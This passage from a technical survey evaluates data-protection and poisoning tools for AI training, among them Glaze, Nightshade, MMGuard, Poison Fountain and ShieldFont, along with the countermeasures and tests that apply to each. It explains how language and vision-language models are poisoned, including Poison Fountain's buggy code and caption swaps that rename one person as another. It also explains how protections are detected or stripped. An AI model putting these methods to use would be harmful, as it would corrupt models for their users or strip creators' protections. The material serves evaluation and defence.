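|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% | +30.82 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Random patches, class-wise | 48.09% | +12.12 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 47.70% | +11.73 |
| Linearly separable perturbations | 43.31% | +7.34 |
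| Robust error-minimising noise | 41.02% | +5.05 |
| Error-minimising noise, sample-wise | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| One-pixel shortcut with error-minimising noise | 38.98% | +3.01 |
| Error-minimising noise, class-wise | 34.09% | −1.88 |

Models trained on adversarial examples had the lowest ordinary accuracy, at 7.96%, yet they learned the most useful features. Low accuracy is therefore not enough to show that data is private, at least if "private" means that a model learns nothing useful from the images.

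The smallest differences are weaker evidence. Each trained network's score is the highest of 60, which could explain some of a three-point gain over the untrained network, but not a gain of 34 points.

The need for clean data limits the practical threat. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, training on only a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 gave 82.30% accuracy, so a company with 5,000 clean images would do better to ignore the protected images than to salvage features from them. Salvaging features shows that information gets through the protection, but not that the company gains from it. A better test would use far fewer clean images, perhaps ten per class, because a network trained on those alone would do badly and the salvaged features might help.

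### Certified upper bounds

Every result so far describes particular training runs, and another trainer might do better. Wang, Xue and colleagues tried to bound the best result any trainer could get. They define the *true learnability* of a protected dataset as

max over θ in Θ of A(θ)

where A(θ) is the clean test accuracy of a network with parameters θ, and Θ contains all the parameters that training on the dataset could produce. Nobody can compute this maximum for a neural network, so they certify a bound for a smaller region around one surrogate.

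The bound comes from the same calculation as the guarantee against recovery after unlearning. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected data, makes many copies with noise added to its parameters θ̂, and measures their accuracy on clean test data. The *certified (q, η)-learnability* is the accuracy that a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ) of the copies don't exceed, with an allowance for sampling error. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, η is the largest shift in the parameters that the bound covers, and q is the probability with which it holds. The owner doesn't need to know which algorithm the trainer used, only that its parameters came from the region the bound covers.

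The certificate depends heavily on the assumption that a trainer's parameters will end up near the surrogate's. A network with another architecture has a different set of parameters, so the certificate doesn't apply to it. Even within one architecture, swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged but moves its parameters, perhaps out of the certified region. Adversarial training, which recovers most of the accuracy in practice, need not end near a surrogate that learned the shortcut. The paper acknowledges that most real trainers belong to a wider group than the one its certificate covers.

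The region is also small. With 1,000 noisy copies, q = 0.9 and 99% confidence, a tester can certify a shift of at most about 1.3σ. To widen the region, Wang, Xue and colleagues add random noise to the surrogate's parameters during training, so that it tolerates a larger σ. They also optimise the image perturbations under such noise. On ImageNet, the resulting data had certified learnability up to 18.9% lower than data from earlier methods.

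The bound applies to one test set, but an owner can extend it to unseen images of the same kind by adding √(ln(2n/β)/(2N)), where n is the number of copies, N the number of test images and β the accepted chance of error. For n = 1,000, N = 10,000 and β = 0.01, this adds about 2.5 percentage points.

Certification is most informative about trainers whose models stay close to the surrogate. Wang, Xue and colleagues raised the accuracy of a network trained on error-minimising noise from about 10% to nearly 80% by fine-tuning it on 5% to 10% of the clean data, with only small changes to its parameters. Low accuracy at θ̂ therefore doesn't rule out much higher accuracy at nearby parameters.

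### Detecting protected data

A trainer who detects that data is protected can choose a countermeasure or discard the data. Discarding it suits a photographer who only wants to be left out of training. Detection therefore doesn't always defeat the owner's purpose, though it does if the owner wanted the trainer to waste months on a bad model.

Zhu, Yu and Gao check a whole dataset by training a very simple two-layer network on it. The network fitted 57.33% of clean CIFAR-10 training images, but at least 97.52% when the images carried any of six kinds of noise. They flag a dataset if the network fits more than 70% of it. In another test, they shift every pixel value up or down by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, which badly damages the real content but leaves the noise usable. When they subtracted 0.5, a ResNet-18 trained on the shifted images scored 49.08% on ordinary validation images if the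 training data was clean, and at least 97.85% if it carried the noise.

The pixel-shift test still flagged all five kinds of noise when 60% of the images carried it, but at 40% it flagged only two, both narrowly. The 70% threshold also works better for CIFAR-10 than for easier data. A linear classifier correctly labels about nine in ten clean images of handwritten digits, so the simple-network test would flag a dataset of them even though nobody had tampered with it. The threshold should be based on comparable clean data, if the trainer has any.

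Yu, Zheng and colleagues find individual altered images by relying on networks learning the noise faster than the content. They train a network briefly on a random half of the dataset and test it on the other half. The images it gets wrong are probably clean, so the researchers move those into a duplicate set of classes ("clean sparrow" alongside "sparrow") and repeat with a new random split. The duplicate classes draw other clean images away from the original classes. Once during the process, the researchers check the duplicate classes for altered images and move any they find back. They stop when a round changes fewer than 2% of the labels.

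The detection error is the average of the error rates on clean and altered images, so guessing gives 50%. For error-minimising noise, the error was 1.5% when 80% of CIFAR-10 was altered and 11.4% when 20% was. Autoregressive noise was much harder to detect, with errors of 21.7% and 49.0% at the same proportions.

They also tried TeCo, a detector for backdoor triggers that checks how consistently a model's predictions change as an image is corrupted. Its average error was 50.1%. A backdoor trigger changes the model's prediction for an image, while the noise in unlearnable data usually supports the label the image already has, so TeCo has no such change to detect. A clean result from a backdoor scanner is therefore not evidence that a dataset is free of unlearnable images.

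### Comparing results across papers

The failure of one countermeasure is weak evidence that data is unlearnable. Zhu, Yu and Gao tested six countermeasures on eight kinds of protected data. Each countermeasure left accuracy below 74% on at least one kind, but for every kind, at least one countermeasure gave accuracy of 83.84% or more. A trainer who has a few clean images can try all six and use those images to pick the best.

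Results for the same countermeasure also vary between laboratories. Against error-maximising noise, UEraser reached 47.46% in tests by Zhu, Yu and Gao but 88.39% in tests by Dang and colleagues. Differences in the noise, the training schedule or the version of UEraser could each explain part of the gap, but neither paper shows which of them do.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2024) built *APBench*, a public benchmark for running protections and countermeasures under common settings. It also covers two methods aimed at models that learn without labels. They conclude that existing methods are badly inadequate for protecting individual privacy. Dang and colleagues took their version of UEraser from *APBench*, which makes their comparison easier to repeat. But a benchmark contains only existing countermeasures, so passing it can't replace an adaptive test.

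### What a test report should state

- The share of the training data that carries noise, the number of clean labelled images the trainer has, and whether the trainer knows the method or has a pretrained network.
- The size limit on the noise, whether it is sample-wise or class-wise, and the surrogate's architecture and starting weights.
- Clean test accuracy for several architectures, at least one of them unlike the surrogate, with the spread over repeated runs.
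- The highest accuracy in any epoch alongside the final accuracy.
- A separate result for each countermeasure, including adversarial training at several limits, projection, compression and fine-tuning with frozen early layers, and for at least one designed against this particular noise.
- Accuracy on clean data under each of the same procedures and, for partly protected data, the clean-subset baseline.
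- For a privacy claim, the accuracy with a new final layer, compared with an untrained network and with a network trained only on the same clean images.
- For a certificate, the values of q, η and σ, the number of noisy copies, and how far apart separate training runs end.
- Whether a simple detector finds the altered data, and at what share of the dataset it stops working.
- The date of the tests and a link to the altered files, so that other people can try later methods on them.

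## Classifying protection and sabotage tools in circulation

Artists, writers and website owners can download tools meant to keep AI companies from profiting from their work. The tools are named after things like cloaks, glazes, poisons and shields, and it is hard to tell from the names what each one does to a model. Most of the models they target differ from the bird classifier because they have already learned a lot about faces, paintings or English during pretraining.

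The sorting procedure still works if "input" includes a prompt and "output" includes a generated picture or text. The table applies it to six tools in circulation and to MMGuard, a research method for protecting images and text together.

| Tool | What its user alters | Outputs meant to fail | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Photographs of one person, before a recogniser trains on them | That person's name, given an unaltered photograph | Unlearnable data covering one class |
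| LowKey | Reference photographs that a finished model searches | Matches with new photographs of the same person | Adversarial example |
| Glaze | An artist's pictures, before somebody fine-tunes a generator on them | Imitations of the artist's style | Unlearnable data |
| Nightshade | Pictures of a chosen concept, before training | Pictures of that concept | Targeted poisoning; availability poisoning on a large scale |
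| MMGuard | Images and the questions that go with them, before fine-tuning | Answers about unaltered images | Unlearnable data |
| Poison Fountain | Nothing of the user's own; it supplies faulty code | Programming in general | Availability poisoning |
| ShieldFont | Words in a web page's source code | None that its makers claim | None of the five |

### Fawkes and LowKey

Both tools shift the numerical features that a recognition system computes from a face by slightly changing the photographs people post online. They are based on different assumptions about how the photographs will be used.

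Fawkes, released in 2020 by Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, alters selfies so that their features resemble somebody else's. If a company scrapes the photographer's altered selfies and trains a recogniser to name her, the recogniser learns to connect her name with the wrong features. It should then fail to name her when a camera captures her real face. Her selfies carry the correct name and the errors fall on unaltered photographs, so this is unlearnable data for one class, like the photographs of the 50 protected people in the WebFace experiment. The test used there also suits Fawkes, because it measures accuracy separately for protected and unprotected people. Shan and colleagues reported more than 95% protection.

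LowKey, which Valeriia Cherepanova and colleagues released in 2021, is designed to protect people from face recognition systems that never train on their photographs. The operator of such a system keeps a gallery of reference photographs, and an already trained network compares each new photograph with them. This kind of matching still worked on the protected people in the WebFace experiment. LowKey alters the gallery photograph so that its features no longer match those of a new picture of the same face. The altered photograph is an adversarial example because the network's parameters stay fixed, even though the alteration is in the database and the picture being searched for is clean. A tester can fill a gallery with altered photographs and search it with clean ones, without training anything. Cherepanova and colleagues reported that LowKey cut the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's recognition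 services to below 1%.

The two categories can overlap. If an operator freezes a pretrained network and fits only a small classifier to its features, Fawkes has to fool the frozen network much as LowKey does. The category therefore depends on whether the operator trains the network or freezes it, which the person posting the selfie won't know. A useful test of either tool would cover both cases.

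Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools in 2021 and found two ways around them. An operator could wait for a newer recognition model, which the old alterations often didn't fool, or avoid the wait by running the tools on other photographs and training a model to withstand the changes.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone can imitate a living painter by fine-tuning a pretrained image generator on a small collection of her work. Glaze, also from the University of Chicago, alters the paintings so that a generator's image encoder detects a different style, while people see almost no change. The imitator's generator then learns the wrong style. The altered paintings fit the definition of unlearnable data, but they target only the painter's style, and the generator should still draw everything else normally.

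Clean test accuracy doesn't apply to image generators because a prompt has no single correct picture. A tester can fine-tune one copy of a generator on the altered paintings and another on the originals, give both the same prompts, and ask people who know the artist's work to judge how closely each copy imitates the style. The evaluation of Glaze also relied on artists' judgements. The tester also needs a third copy with no fine-tuning, because a well-known painter's style may already be in the pretraining data, and altering new uploads can't remove it.

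Nightshade comes from the same laboratory but attacks a concept. Its user might alter pictures of dogs so that an image generator processes them as cats, while the captions still say "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when asked for dogs. This is targeted poisoning because the attacker chooses the wrong output, though the target is a whole concept rather than one photograph. It is not a backdoor because "dog" is too ordinary a word to count as a hidden trigger. In the Nightshade experiments, the damage also spread to related concepts, and enough attacks on different concepts could stop a generator from producing meaningful pictures, which is availability poisoning. A tester should prompt for the poisoned concept, related concepts and unrelated ones, and vary the number of poisoned pictures.

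Nightshade does little directly for the person who uses it. A painter who runs it on her dog pictures may help make a generator worse at producing dogs, but the generator could still learn her style. Its makers present it as a way to raise the cost of training on unlicensed pictures, and offer Glaze for protecting a style. Press coverage tends to treat the two as doing the same thing. Scientific American describes both as "cloaking" tools, and Fstoppers' *A New Font Reads Normally to You but Feeds AI Scrapers Nonsense* gives one description for both. An artist who relied on either account might use only Nightshade and expect it to prevent imitations.

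#### An independent test of both

By June 2025, people had downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025). That month, researchers from Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio announced LightShed, a method for getting around them. LightShed first checks whether a picture carries a known kind of protection. It learns from publicly available examples what the perturbations look like, then removes them from the picture. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection.

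A company that can only detect altered pictures can still discard them, which defeats Nightshade's sabotage but may suit an artist who used Glaze to stay out of training. Removing the alterations defeats both tools, so it is the more serious result for artists. Hanna Foerster, who led the work, presented it as a reason to build stronger tools and said that artists need to know they are still at risk.

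Glaze's makers changed the software in version 2.1 to resist a new attack, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze* page, and version 2.2 is now current. An update can't protect copies of artwork that a company already has.

### What "unlearnable" means for a model that already knows the subject

Low clean accuracy was a reasonable sign of protection for a bird classifier trained from scratch, because it would be guessing if it had learned nothing from its training pictures. But a pretrained model that learns nothing from new data keeps the abilities it already had, so it might still answer 75% of questions correctly after training on perfectly protected data.

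The word keeps its meaning if it refers to what the data adds. Let A₀ be the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, A₁ its accuracy after fine-tuning on clean data, and A₂ its accuracy after fine-tuning on the protected version. Then

share of the gain kept = (A₂ − A₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

A share of zero or less means the trainer gained nothing, and 100% means the protection had no effect. This is the same comparison as with the clean subset, but with the pretrained model as the baseline.

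Zhao and colleagues report all three accuracies in their tests of MMGuard, which adds noise of up to 8/255 to each image and a few extra words to the question. Both are chosen to make the right answer easy for the model to predict from them. The most realistic test was on five models that had not been used to compute the changes. The table shows some of the results for one version of the method, with the last column calculated from the other three. The RealWorldQA questions are about everyday scenes, and the TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs.

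| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | Protected data | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, RealWorldQA | 54.9% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Llama, RealWorldQA | 49.7% | 56.6% | 52.9% | 46% |
| Gemma, TextVQA | 54.5% | 83.0% | 75.5% | 74% |
| Llama, TextVQA | 14.5% | 82.0% | 76.0% | 91% |
| GLM, TextVQA | 0.0% | 85.0% | 82.0% | 96% |

Only the first row meets the strict standard. Zhao and colleagues measure success by how far the score falls below that of clean fine-tuning, so InternVL's 5.9-point drop and Llama's 6.0-point drop on TextVQA look equally good. But InternVL's trainer gained nothing, while Llama's kept nearly all of the benefit of fine-tuning.

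The share also has a weakness. A vision-language model that scores 0% on reading signs can probably read text, but didn't answer in the form the test expected until fine-tuning taught it to. Much of the gain in the last two rows may therefore have little to do with the content of the photographs, which is what an owner would want to protect. A fairer baseline would be the untuned model's score when given a few examples of the expected answers.

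The drops are small enough that chance could matter in any single case. All the TextVQA accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. With that many questions, the sampling error on a score near 80% would be almost three points. But every version of MMGuard lowered accuracy on all five models in all six tests, so the effect is hard to doubt. Noise on the images alone was less reliable and raised Llama's score on RealWorldQA by 4.8 points. MMGuard often removed the whole gain on the model used to compute the changes, but an owner will rarely know which model a company will fine-tune.

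Zhao and colleagues also tried countermeasures. When they cleaned the images and normalised the text, accuracy came within four points of that from clean data treated the same way. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 28 points on clean RealWorldQA data, so a trainer would have no reason to use it. They also fine-tuned on mixtures of protected and clean data, and accuracy was lower than with fully clean data in nearly every mixture. They didn't compare these results with fine-tuning on the clean part alone, so the test doesn't show whether the protected part did any harm.

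People are likely to notice the extra words. Three human experts and three language models rated the naturalness of the text on a scale of 1 to 3, and the average fell from 2.86 to 2.00. A photographer could perhaps accept such text in a training set she licenses out, but it would look odd under a picture on her website.

#### A method called unlearnable that renames a person

*The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* uses the word "unlearnable" in a different sense. Its strongest method changes only the captions of photographs of Donald Trump, so that they name Joe Biden. After fine-tuning on 20 such pairs alongside ordinary captioned images, the model LLaVA-1.5 identified Trump in 0% of 200 test photographs, compared with 96.5% when the captions were correct. With only five pairs, it identified him in 27%, compared with 70% when the captions were correct.

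The captions give the wrong man's name, so the paper's description of them as free of factual misinformation is difficult to accept. The sorting procedure treats the caption as the label, and a wrong label rules out unlearnable data. The method is instead targeted poisoning of one person's identity. The paper mainly measures how often the model still names Trump, which doesn't show whether it now outputs "Biden" or fails to answer. A test suited to targeted poisoning would count the answers that name Biden and check that the model still recognises other people.

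For anyone hoping to use the method for privacy, it matters whether a model stops recognising a person or confidently gives another person's name. The first makes the model less intrusive, but the second may cause trouble for both people. Image noise was no substitute for the method in these experiments. In a test with celebrities, recognition of Brad Pitt rose from 55.6% without noise to at least 98.6% with noise alone.

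### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Its organisers, who reportedly work for large US AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity. They write on the project's website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*).

Website owners take part by hiding links in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so the text is its own label, and a bug amounts to a wrong label. This is availability poisoning because the organisers want models to get worse at programming in general, or worse altogether, and they use no trigger and seek no single answer.

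It doesn't protect the website that takes part. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds the hidden links to pages served to visitors who haven't logged in. By default it also marks the poisoned pages as off limits in the site's robots.txt file, so a crawler that follows the rules should never collect them. The forum's real posts stay unaltered, and a crawler that ignores the rules can learn from them as easily as before.

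The project's page also states that small amounts of poisoned data can significantly damage a language model. The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues doesn't support this, because it concerns a backdoor. Damaging a model with faulty code that has no trigger is probably much harder, because all the working code in the training set counteracts it.

One could test the faulty code's effect by training two models on data that differs only in whether it includes that code, applying the company's usual filtering to both datasets, and comparing the models on programming tasks. The filtering is necessary because, although supporters hope to serve crawlers a terabyte a day by the end of 2026, only the part that gets through the filters could affect a model. Landymore leaves open whether companies will be able to filter it out. They can at least run code to see whether it works, which they can't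 do with prose.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes a wider movement with the same goal of making chatbots less useful. "Poison" fits that goal, but the press has also used the word for a tool whose makers claim it does much less.

### ShieldFont and the poison headlines

ShieldFont is a free web font by the Brazilian studio Seneda & Abrucio and the Danish type foundry Playtype. Fstoppers dates its launch to October 2025, though most coverage came in summer 2026. The font relies on people reading the page on the screen while most large-scale scrapers copy its source code.

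ShieldFont's encoder replaces about a quarter of the content words in the source code of an author's text. In one example, it replaces "horse" with "engine". The font then draws "horse" on the screen wherever the code has "engine", using a standard feature intended for joining letters such as "f" and "i". TechSpot reports that the makers sorted words into about 250 pools, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. This is meant to keep the text fluent enough to pass AI companies' quality filters, but the result isn't always fluent. ShieldFont's *Live demo* includes the phrase "every walk that dubbed into a overview".

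ShieldFont differs from unlearnable data, although in both cases the owner alters the material before release and people see no difference. An unlearnable picture gives the company the real content along with a perturbation that stops a model from learning it, whereas ShieldFont withholds some of the content and substitutes other words. A model can learn from those words, so what it learns about horses will be wrong, but most of the sentence is intact.

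Based on its makers' own figures, the tool seems to protect text largely by getting it excluded from training datasets. The makers ran shielded passages through FineWeb-Edu, a filter for building such datasets, and about one in ten of those that had passed before shielding still passed. They also found that 55.8% of shielded passages no longer made their original factual claim. If that rate held among the passages that still passed, then of every 100 the filter would once have accepted, about 90 would be excluded, six would enter the dataset with a changed claim and four would enter with the original claim intact. The number with intact claims could be higher, since passages with milder changes are probably more likely to pass.

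The first filter would remove nine-tenths of the poisoned text, which could please a writer who wants to be left out of training but not someone hoping to corrupt a model. Foley (2026), in *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*, describes a newer font, Sans AI, whose text turns into nonsense when a bot scrapes it. Nonsense should be even easier to filter out, so this font also suits exclusion better than sabotage.

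ShieldFont's makers write on the project's code page that "we do not claim it damages the model that trains on it". Their stated aim in the white paper, as quoted in Ars Technica's *The web’s newest weapon against AI scrapers is a font* (2026), is a "practical opt-out" that also disrupts what scrapers collect if they ignore it. Creative Bloq's *Type designers have created a free font that "poisons" AI* nevertheless classes ShieldFont as a sabotage tool. Posch (2026), in *ShieldFont*, goes further and suggests that it might make ChatGPT and similar systems produce "really funny output" in future. A reader would expect chatbots to start confusing horses with engines, but replacing "horse" with "engine" on one website leaves "horse" unchanged on millions of others.

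A tester can check the narrower claim without training a model, by collecting a shielded page in the ways a scraper might and seeing how much of the original meaning comes through. Copying the source code gives the altered words. Taking a screenshot and running text recognition on it gives the real ones, as does reading the font file, which has to contain the whole list of substitutions to work. The makers read their own font file this way and recovered every pair of words without an error. They accept that a determined scraper can get through and aim only to make mass collection more expensive.

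The wrong words also reach legitimate tools that read the source code, such as search engines, translation tools and the screen readers that blind people use. The makers offer a button that reveals the real text after the browser solves a computing puzzle, which takes about 2.5 seconds in a desktop browser. They don't recommend a harder puzzle, because scrapers would switch to text recognition once it took less computing than the puzzle, and the longer wait would then affect only readers.

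#### A false page that no model trained on

The word "poisoning" can also mislead readers about when an effect occurs. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up article ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They probably found the article through a web search when someone asked a relevant question, since a day is very little time for a company to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. The headline, however, suggests that the lie entered the models through training.

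If so, nobody has altered a model, and machine unlearning has nothing to remove. Taking down the page or correcting the search results could be enough to end the false ranking, though the headline might lead readers to expect it to persist until the companies retrain. Asking the same question with web search switched off is a way to check. A chatbot that still names the journalist has probably learned the claim in training, and one that no longer does was reading the page.
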